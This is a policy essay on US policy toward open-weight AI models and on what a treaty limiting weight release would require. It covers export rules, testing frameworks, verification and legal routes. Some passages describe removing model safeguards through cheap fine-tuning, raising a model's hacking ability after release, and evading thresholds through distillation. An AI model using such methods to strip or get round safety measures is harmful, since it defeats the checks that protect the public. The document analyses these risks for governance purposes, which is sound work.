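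The argument about incumbents holds, and may grow stronger with time. Hedlin cites a July 2026 AISI estimate that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If governments set the threshold at the level the best closed models had just reached, open developers would reach it within about half a year. After that they could not publish any model that was better at hacking, while closed companies kept improving their products. Since hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, open models might fall behind in programming too. Raising the threshold as defences improved would help, but closed developers would often be best placed to say whether defences had improved.

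A higher threshold would give open developers more freedom, but it would also allow the release of more dangerous models before the limit applied. Hall writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that American safety policy relies heavily on safeguards that developers control, and that each strong open model from China makes those safeguards less effective. An administration that took Vance's concern for small companies seriously could still accept the limit, but it would have to decide how much competition it was willing to lose.

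## US policy on open-weight models

A limit on weight release would restrict which models American companies could publish, unlike many proposed international AI agreements, such as those on incident reporting or shared testing methods. It would also conflict with the Trump administration's policy, adopted in July 2025, of encouraging American developers to publish strong models so that people at home and abroad will build on them. Even an administration with no objection to AI treaties in general could therefore object to this one.

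### The case for American open models

The *2025 AI Action Plan* gives several practical reasons for encouraging open models. Start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. Many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and they can run an open model on their own machines. Academic researchers often need the weights to do rigorous experiments.

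The plan also made a foreign-policy argument. Open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so the administration wanted the leading ones to be "founded on American values". Once a company or ministry has adapted a model to its language and written software around it, it has good reason to stay with that developer's next version. Many governments are now choosing models to build on. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the compilers of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 projects to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least some of their work.

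In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that the strongest open-weight models had come from Chinese laboratories since 2025. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that month, ranked fourth among all models on one widely used index. Nvidia released an American alternative, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on the same index, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model.

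An essay in Lawfare, a website on national security law, compares Chinese open-weight models to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold in Africa. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison is imperfect because a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. The essay argues, however, that the weights are of little use without the surrounding technology, which Chinese companies also supply.

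The Action Plan left the decision to publish a model with its developer, and its five recommendations on open models were modest. One proposed a financial market in which start-ups and academics could buy computing power without signing long contracts. Two would expand a national programme that shares computing, models and data with researchers. The other two called for a new federal research strategy and meetings to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The government would not pay anyone to publish weights, and the section on open models did not discuss what to do if a published model turned out to be dangerous.

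### The 2024 report and the January 2025 export rule

The Biden administration was more cautious but reached a similar position. According to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, the administration's 2023 executive order on AI barely addressed open models, except to require testing before release for any model, open or closed, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The order also led to a report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on internet policy.

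In its July 2024 report, the NTIA assessed how much danger open weights added to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks, and found too little evidence to justify restricting the weights. It did not rule out later restrictions, and it advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew. That advice still makes sense, but the finding behind it is out of date, because nobody could then download a model with hacking ability like GLM-5.2's.

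In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. It mostly dealt with chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights needed no licence. Gomes quotes the department's explanation that the economic and social benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting its export would achieve little when anyone could download an equally powerful model. The exemption would therefore have covered more closed models each time a developer released a stronger open one.

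If a company abroad trained an advanced model on American chips, US controls applied to the weights unless the company published them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this rule had the side effect of giving foreign developers a reason to publish their weights, which cannot be undone.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration objected to the rule's complexity and its effect on chip sales, not its leniency towards open models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported a year later that the Commerce Department was still not enforcing the part on model weights.

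### Government access before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in response to AI's growing ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer could ask officials whether a model it was training counted as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partners, which officials would help choose. The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing or clearance for developing or publishing models.

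The framework suits closed models better than open ones. The developer of a closed model can give it to the government first, then to power companies and software makers, and only later to the public, which gives each group time to repair its systems. The developer of an open model could do the same before publication, but once it publishes the weights, everyone, including criminals, gets the model on the same day.

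As Khawam describes, on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign person, even one living in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The company negotiated instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

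According to Lawfare, three foreign developers responded to the US directive within two days. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". None of them could have trained a model in that time, so the directive can only have affected their timing and advertising. Still, it gave foreign customers a concrete reason to prefer a model they could download.

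In mid-July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use new closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen those customers themselves. CNBC cited two unnamed people, one of whom said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. It linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new programme for finding and fixing software weaknesses with private companies. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

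The denial may be legally correct, but it does not describe the companies' position very well. A developer that had seen the Commerce Department shut down a rival's product in June would hesitate to refuse a voluntary request in July. OpenAI had already said that it was limiting new models to trusted partners at the government's request. The claim about explicit approval is less certain because it depends on one anonymous source. None of these measures applied to open-weight models.

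### The July open letter

On 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations published a letter defending open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the first signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the letter came amid growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models, partly to slow the spread of Chinese ones.

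Much of the letter repeated the Action Plan's arguments about access, competition and control over one's own data. The signatories also discussed safety, which the plan's section on open models had not. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that more outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model. They also argued that relying on a few closed models is itself dangerous, because criminals can break into those too and a single failure would affect everyone. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

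The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later, much as the NTIA had, but it is hard to decide when to impose them. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", similar to the State Department's "real-world harms". Protections that wait for such harms would often come too late for model weights. A government could instead act on test results.

Many of the signatories would lose money if there were a limit on releasing weights. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Tom's Hardware noted that all the model developers on the list already publish weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories. The signatories' interests indicate how strongly American businesses would oppose a treaty, though they do not make the signatories' arguments wrong.

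Dario Amodei replied a few days later on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever supported a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

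Whether publishing model weights helps defenders probably depends on the danger. A company that uses an open model to find a weakness in its software can often repair it within days, so publication may help defenders if they get enough warning. Nobody can repair a weakness in the human immune system that quickly, so the signatories' case is much weaker for a model that could help make a biological weapon. Their letter gave examples only from cybersecurity, where their argument is strongest.

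Amodei proposed mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He wrote that testing would have to be global to work and that China would need to take part, which comes close to asking for an international agreement. He did not say what should happen to an open model that failed. If nobody were allowed to publish it, mandatory testing would limit the release of weights.

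### The testing framework and the White House Accord

On 4 August officials showed the new testing framework to executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the framework exempted open-weight models for now, and that officials were considering whether to include them. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering open models made by US companies. The difference may matter little in practice, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to voluntarily submit an unreleased model to the US government.

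The administration gave no detailed public explanation for the exemption. It fits the Action Plan's promise of a supportive environment for open models. There was also a practical case for it, because the best American open models were weaker than the closed ones the government was already testing, and officials would probably have learned little from them about new dangers. That reason will no longer apply if an American company publishes a model near the frontier, and the government would have no agreed procedure for examining such a model before its release.

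The government also kept the framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported critics' warnings that officials might be quietly deciding who got a head start in the AI race. A coalition of advocates wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy would also cause trouble abroad, because another government cannot match a US threshold, or tell whether American companies are complying with it, without knowing what it is.

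On 29 September, AI companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Under the first deadlines, reported in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

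None of those measures limits the publication of weights. They concern how a company supervises its own work, whether its models are open or closed. The six companies include Meta and Nvidia, which signed the July letter, so the accord covers some developers of open models. An auditor might ask how Nvidia decides that a model is safe to publish, but a voluntary standard on internal controls would not let the government block the release. The six do not include smaller American developers of open models or any of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest ones.

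### US measures on Chinese open models

The administration has been readier to consider restrictions on Chinese open models, though it had adopted no general ban by mid-October 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, describes several ideas that officials had considered and dropped:

- The Commerce Department examined putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence.
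- Security agencies thought about warning businesses against Chinese models.
- A proposed executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them.
- Commerce officials drafted rules that would have used the government's powers over supply chains.

Officials worried about harming innovation had blocked these plans. By July 2026 several of them had left, and Kimi K3 had alarmed those who remained. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model. According to Axios, officials now favoured discouraging the use of Chinese models gradually, through federal purchasing rules, the threat of being added to the Entity List, and publicity about security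 risks. One source called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and by then an outside adviser, opposed restrictions, writing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios's sources said that every few months big AI companies or their allies had brought officials proposals to restrict open models, but none had become policy. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argued on security grounds that restrictions would make it harder for American researchers to study Chinese models, whose weights they can examine today, while everyone else could still use them.

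Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a huge scale. Bills to keep Chinese models out of federal systems were pending in Congress. Anthropic had introduced technical defences that it said cut the amount of reasoning others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to act.

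American companies were also trying to compete. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia had invested about $800 million, published its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for each query, which makes it cheaper to run than if it used them all.

All the measures on Chinese models would restrict who uses them in the United States. They could protect federal agencies from hidden flaws and American developers from cheap competitors, but they would not stop a criminal in another country from downloading the same weights. They are therefore a poor substitute for a treaty limiting the release of weights.

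### Whether companies are publishing less

If developers were abandoning open release anyway, the United States would lose much less by joining a treaty. In October the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, in which Vivek Chilukuri described China's new draft export controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. This is evidence about the Chinese government, but developers' own behaviour is more mixed.

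daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a summary of a blog post from May 2026, reports that Meta had stopped publishing the weights of its newest models and that Alibaba was offering more of its own only through an API. Moonshot and Mistral had added restrictive conditions to their licences. The post compares open models to generic medicines, which keep the prices of branded ones down, and warns that a few laboratories could soon charge what they liked.

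Later releases suggest that the retreat was only partial. Alibaba said in July that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. In September Hedlin listed Qwen3.8 among the leading open models, along with Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Meta had published Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal device. Companies still publish many open models, but Meta, once the best-known American open developer, seems to have become more selective about which ones it releases.

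Chinese government policy may change the supply of open-weight models more than company strategy does. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to let companies freely publish models with basic abilities, review the security of frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. According to the Straits Times column on the draft controls, a cut-off could hurt start-ups and research institutions worldwide even more than it would hurt the Chinese AI industry.

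If China retreated from releasing open-weight models, a treaty limiting such releases would be easier for Beijing to accept, because it would be promising to do something it already did. But American developers would also have a chance to win over the businesses and governments that Chinese companies no longer supplied with new models. An administration that wanted American open models to become global standards might then be less willing to limit them than it is now.

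### Stricter treatment of closed models

US policy is now strictest towards the models that developers can most easily control. An American company with a powerful closed model may give the government 30 days of access, let officials help choose its first customers, and still face a sudden demand for an export licence. A company that publishes its model's weights has faced none of this, although it could not correct a mistake after release. As Tech Policy Press points out, open-weight models have escaped export controls partly because nobody can contain them once they are public, but that is a reason to check them earlier.

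There are better explanations for the difference. American open models so far have been less capable than closed ones, and the administration sees them as a way to compete with China. It is also less clear that US law lets the government stop a company from publishing. The first explanation will hold only for a limited time. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, anyone could download a model by early 2027 with the abilities that worried officials in a closed model in June 2026.

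The administration objects mainly to foreigners making the rules, so it can influence releases at home and reject international limits without contradicting itself. But it can no longer argue convincingly that any government control over releases would ruin the industry, because it has imposed such control on Anthropic and requested it from OpenAI, and both companies are still developing new models. If officials extended the testing framework to open models, as they were considering in August, the United States would be examining weights before publication under its own rules. It would still have to decide whether a bad result could stop a release, and whether to promise other countries that it would stop one.

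## What a treaty restricting weight release would require

A treaty restricting weight release would have to be more precise than anything the US government has so far asked of American companies. It would have to specify who is barred from publishing, what they may not publish, the threshold above which the ban applies, and who decides. The simplest version would require each party to forbid anyone under its jurisdiction from making a covered model's weights public.

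### The terms of the obligation

The ban would have to cover more than the developer. If it applied only to the company that trained a model, another company could publish a copy, and a site such as Hugging Face could host it. The ban would also have to cover people who modify a published model and upload the result.

A treaty would also need to define "available to the public." LLaMA's weights leaked to the public even though the developer had given them only to approved researchers. A treaty might therefore need to limit how many outsiders may hold restricted weights, as well as forbid open downloads.

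The parties could have an international body rule on each release, but the United States would almost certainly reject that. If each government ruled on its own developers' models instead, the governments would need a common test, or one could approve a model that another would have stopped.

A treaty could also require governments to make companies protect weights against theft, or it could cap training. Restricting release, securing weights and capping training are separate duties, and a country could fulfil one while breaching another. A company that keeps its best model on a badly guarded server has failed to secure the weights, even though it has not released them. A company that trains an enormous model, guards it well and sells access to it has breached only a training cap. The cap would be by far the most burdensome of the three for the United States, because it would limit the closed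 models on which the American lead depends. American companies already have good commercial reasons to prevent theft.

Existing proposals combine these duties differently. One review of treaty ideas, announced in the forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out*, recommends auditing developers' models and information security above a compute threshold. ICT4Peace (2026) would limit binding rules to extreme cross-border risks from systems above "a compute-and-capability threshold", and leave most other AI policy to national governments. CFG's *Beyond the binary* addresses release itself, proposing tiers that let developers publish a model more freely the better they have demonstrated its safety.

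### The November 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed draft, and it goes much further than limiting release. Its fifteen articles, each with a commentary, would stop every country from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be built safely, which could take decades. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation known for arguing that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

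The draft sets its limits in training operations:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the agreement more than 10^23 operations of further training.

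These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the maximum. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) has the same figures. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on release largely avoids that difficulty, because the model has already been trained before anyone releases it.

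To enforce the cap, governments would have to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would gradually defeat a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then after *t* years:

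equivalent compute at the start = actual compute × 3^t

After three years, a permitted training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10^25. The draft therefore prohibits or monitors research on more efficient training of general-purpose models and on better AI chips, and bars countries from helping anyone publish the prohibited research. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

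No article forbids publishing weights as such. A country could release any model it had lawfully trained, on the assumption that models below the cap are not dangerous enough to worry about. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models were above the cap by mid-2025, many of them open. They concede that nobody can stop people from using those models, and try only to prevent large modifications. Small modifications would remain easy. The 10^22 operations allowed without permission would be enough to fine-tune a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion tokens. A hundred one-page examples can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, and they contain fewer than 100,000 tokens.

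The United States and China would initially form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so other countries could not outvote Washington. A technical body could tighten thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Inspecting a suspected secret site would also require the Council's approval, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, whose work the draft treaty protects, and on whistleblowers, to whom parties would offer asylum.

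Penalties start with extra monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, a party could sabotage or bomb data centres to stop superintelligence from being built, even in a country that had never joined. Such threats might stop a training run, but they would do much less to enforce a limit on release, because an attack cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have already copied.

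Scher and colleagues also describe a hypothetical series of steps toward the agreement. The two presidents would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Their governments would next set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems, and warn each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before bringing the full agreement into force. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles an early step, though neither government has described it as leading to limits. A separate list of measures that governments could begin now includes working with China on standards for open weights and for tests of biological and similar risks. That work could lead to a treaty on weight release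 without the rest of the draft agreement.

Under the full agreement, a Chinese inspector could refuse permission for an American company's training run, which is close to what Trump and Kratsios say they fear.

### Duration and withdrawal

The draft agreement would last indefinitely. A country could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters. The United States seems very unlikely to accept that condition.

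Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes an easier exit. Finke assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to a cap on training compute, and asks when they should relax it. None of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, defines the success that would bring it to an end. They mainly deal with a country that wants to leave early. Finke recommends this sequence:

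1. The limits apply for five years. During that time a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
2. If the parties accept those conditions, they relax the limits as AI developers and governments meet them.
3. If the parties cannot agree, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it.
4. Any party may withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

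The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. A treaty limiting the release of weights would have to set the period differently, because a company can upload a finished model in an afternoon. Defenders would need enough time to prepare for the models a departing country was likely to release. Four months might be enough to repair software, but not to develop a vaccine.

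If the limits had a fixed term, developers could prepare for their expiry. Finke identifies this weakness in limits on training. It would be worse for limits on release, because developers could keep several finished models in reserve and publish them all at once when the term ended.

Finke also suggests that a limit based directly on dangerous abilities might not need conditions for relaxing it, because it would restrict only what was dangerous. This reasoning applies less to published models, because the threshold should rise as defences improve. A five-year review would be too slow, so the parties would need a quicker way to revise the threshold.

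### Checking compliance

A limit on release is easier to verify than a cap on training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of large computing clusters follow the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes searching for hidden data centres. A release limit could mostly avoid that search, because a secret model doesn't breach the limit until someone publishes its weights.

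Verification would begin when a developer told its government that it wanted to publish a model. The government would test the model, and other parties to the treaty would want evidence that the test was honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says the main difficulties are making sure that testers have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that work. A sealed area of a chip could help by running only code both sides have approved and releasing only the results they have agreed to share. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, but today's chips might not withstand an attack by a capable state.

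Secrecy is less of an obstacle when the developer plans to publish the weights anyway, though it still matters if the model fails testing, because the weights must then stay private. If the model passes, outsiders can check that the developer published the version officials tested. They compute the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the testers recorded.

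The type of threshold affects how much outsiders can check after a model is published. A published file shows how many weights a model has, but not how much text the developer trained it on. A model with 100 billion weights takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 16 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 on 20 trillion, but the file is the same size either way. If the limit were 10^25 operations, other governments would need the developer's computing records to tell a lawful release from a breach. With a capability threshold, they could download the model and repeat the tests.

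Leaks are harder to judge because a government that wanted a model in circulation could let a company leak it on purpose, and foreigners would see only a file on a sharing network. Baker and colleagues suggest assigning blame partly by whether the government met a duty to report the breach promptly, since it should normally learn of a breach on its territory before outsiders do. A duty to secure weights would also help, because inadequate protection would then violate the treaty whether or not anyone had intended the leak.

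Checking that duty is more intrusive than watching for publication. Scher and Thiergart propose security strong enough to stop weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of the site. Monitoring by inspectors and cameras could start immediately if governments allowed it, while most of the technical methods need years of development. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are cheaper and have precedents. But one employee can copy a file, and Baker and colleagues doubt that methods relying on personnel can reliably catch violations that need only a few people.

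Even quick detection would come too late to undo a prohibited release, and a country that stopped complying in response would add to the number of dangerous models in circulation. The parties would do better to agree in advance on other penalties, such as sanctions or restrictions on chips, and hope that the threat of them was enough to deter violations.

### A model just under the threshold

Suppose a treaty covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or models that complete more than half the tasks in an agreed hacking test. A company in Country A trains a model with 100 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens, using 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The model completes 45 percent of the tasks. It falls below both limits, and Country A approves the release.

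A month later, someone in Country B fine-tunes the model on two billion tokens of hacking exercises and uploads the new version, which completes 60 percent. The fine-tuning took 1.2 × 10^21 operations, so the total has risen only to 9.6012 × 10^24. The result depends on how the treaty defines its threshold:

| Threshold | The original release | The modified version | Who is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
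| Training compute | Allowed | Still under the limit | Nobody |
| Ability of the model as published | Allowed at 45 percent | Over the limit at 60 percent | Country B, if it failed to take the steps the treaty requires |
| Ability after testers have tried to raise it | Forbidden, if testers also reach 60 percent | Forbidden | Country A, for approving the original release |
| Compute and ability, both over the limit | Allowed | Allowed, because compute is still too low | Nobody |

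The compute threshold in the November 2025 draft is clear, but it does not cover the fine-tuning in Country B that made the model dangerous, which would not have needed permission. The original training run used more than nine times the maximum compute the draft permits, so Country A would have been in breach before it published anything.

Testing each model as published catches the modified version but wrongly places responsibility on Country B, which may have had no warning and may not have joined the treaty. Country A approved the original release, which nobody can reverse. If the person who fine-tuned the model had kept it for private use, there would have been no second publication, and so no breach of a ban on publishing.

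The best option is to have testers try to make the model more dangerous before its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends such worst-case testing, with full access to the weights. It lists fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights, merging with other models and distillation among the changes testers should consider. Testers also need to remove the safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack may still be able to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples can undo even techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, seek protection earlier, by filtering the data used in a model's initial training so that fine-tuning has less dangerous knowledge to bring back.

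Testers will sometimes underestimate what others can do with a model, especially as methods improve. It would be unfair to hold a country in breach for a technique that nobody had discovered when it approved the release. A workable treaty would define compliance as carrying out the agreed tests honestly and leaving a margin below the limit. Governments could follow that rule, but some dangerous releases would still happen without anyone being at fault.

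Distillation makes the threshold even less clear. Someone could train a much smaller model on the answers of a restricted one, using a fraction of the compute. The smaller model's weights would be different, so comparing the files would not reveal the connection. A capability threshold would still apply, because it depends on what a model can do, not how it was made.

### Whether restriction would backfire

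Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering an alternative shifts the danger to places that are harder to monitor. People who want the restricted abilities would use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Countries with few AI chips would suffer most. Gomes cites research that found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. In the other countries, a downloaded model may be the only capable one people can run for themselves.

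Gomes argues that controls push activity out of sight, citing a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both examples show people evading rules, but neither concerns the release of weights. The smugglers and employees were getting products that were already on sale or online, whereas a model that no developer has published can't be passed around unless someone steals a copy.

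Gomes also compares open weights to encryption software, whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s. Both are easy to copy, but programmers could write strong encryption themselves from published mathematics, whereas a frontier model requires a training run that only a few companies can afford. Governments therefore have only a few developers to regulate before the first copy gets out. The comparison is more persuasive for older abilities, which become cheaper to reproduce every year, so a release limit would delay their spread more than prevent it.

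The argument is strongest against a country acting alone, because users could switch to another country's models. A treaty that included both the United States and China would leave them fewer alternatives. If China stayed out, Gomes would probably be right about where demand would move.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) responds to Gomes's point about fine-tuning attacks on closed models by arguing that removing safeguards is far cheaper with open weights and cannot be reversed. One team undid the safety training of a Llama model with 70 billion weights for less than $200.

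Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, but proposes building controls into AI chips instead. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs and provide regular proof of compliance with the rules, and the most capable models would run only on approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. This last rule comes close to a release limit, because people could no longer download a frontier model and run it anywhere. The rule would also take years to introduce, because chips already in use would keep working without the controls.

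The objection about poorer countries is harder to answer. ICT4Peace thinks binding rules will not win broad support unless the same agreement also provides access to AI, for example through shared regional computing and help with adapting open models. A treaty could let those countries use restricted models on monitored servers and keep models below the threshold free to download. American companies might welcome the server arrangement, since they own much of the world's cloud capacity, but countries that wanted open models to reduce their dependence on those companies would have reason to refuse.

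## Legal routes into an agreement and support in Congress

A president who wanted the United States to join such a treaty would have to choose its legal form, which affects how many votes the president needs and how easily a successor can leave. American officials use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do, for agreements that go to the Senate for a two-thirds vote, and most of the binding international agreements the United States makes take other forms. Whatever the form, the government would almost certainly need authority in domestic law before it could stop a company from publishing a model.

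### The four forms

As Mulligan explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report, many agreements need legislation before American courts and agencies can apply them. The four forms also differ in who must approve them and how a later president can leave:

| Form | Who must approve it | Does it bind? | How a later president can leave | Does domestic law have to change? |
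|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present, then the president | Yes | By giving the notice the treaty requires, in practice without a Senate vote | Yes, unless courts can apply the treaty directly |
| Executive agreement with Congress's authority | Majorities in both houses, then the president | Yes | By giving notice, unless Congress has restricted withdrawal | Usually, but Congress can do it in the same act |
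| Executive agreement on the president's sole authority | The president | Yes | By giving notice | Yes, if it puts new duties on companies |
| Political commitment | The president or other officials | No | At any time | It changes no law, and agencies can use only the powers they already have |

Trade agreements usually take the second form. For example, Congress passed a law that approved the deal with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA and made the necessary changes to American rules. A president has the best claim to act alone on matters the Constitution gives to the presidency, such as recognising foreign governments. The 1963 hotline memorandum needed no vote because it concerned how two governments would communicate. The sale and distribution of software are commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress.

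The State Department chooses between the forms using internal rules called the Circular 175 procedure. Officials consider how far an agreement commits the country as a whole, whether it affects state laws, whether it needs new legislation, what form similar agreements have taken and what Congress prefers. A limit on weight release would commit a whole industry, might conflict with state AI laws and would probably need legislation. These factors favour involving Congress, although the procedure leaves officials a good deal of discretion.

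### *Medellín v. Texas* and the need for a statute

An agreement can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in American courts. The Supreme Court held this in the leading case, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Police had not told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to review his case and those of fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply.

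Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with it by six votes to three. The majority accepted that the United States had an international obligation to obey the judgment, but held that the treaties behind that obligation were not self-executing, meaning they could not become enforceable domestic law without an act of Congress. It also held that a presidential memorandum could not replace the missing statute. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of an obligation it acknowledged.

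If a treaty required each party to prohibit the publication of models above a threshold, a US court would probably interpret it as a promise to pass a law. Under that interpretation, a judge would have no basis for ordering an American company to stop publishing such a model unless Congress had passed that law or an existing statute covered the case.

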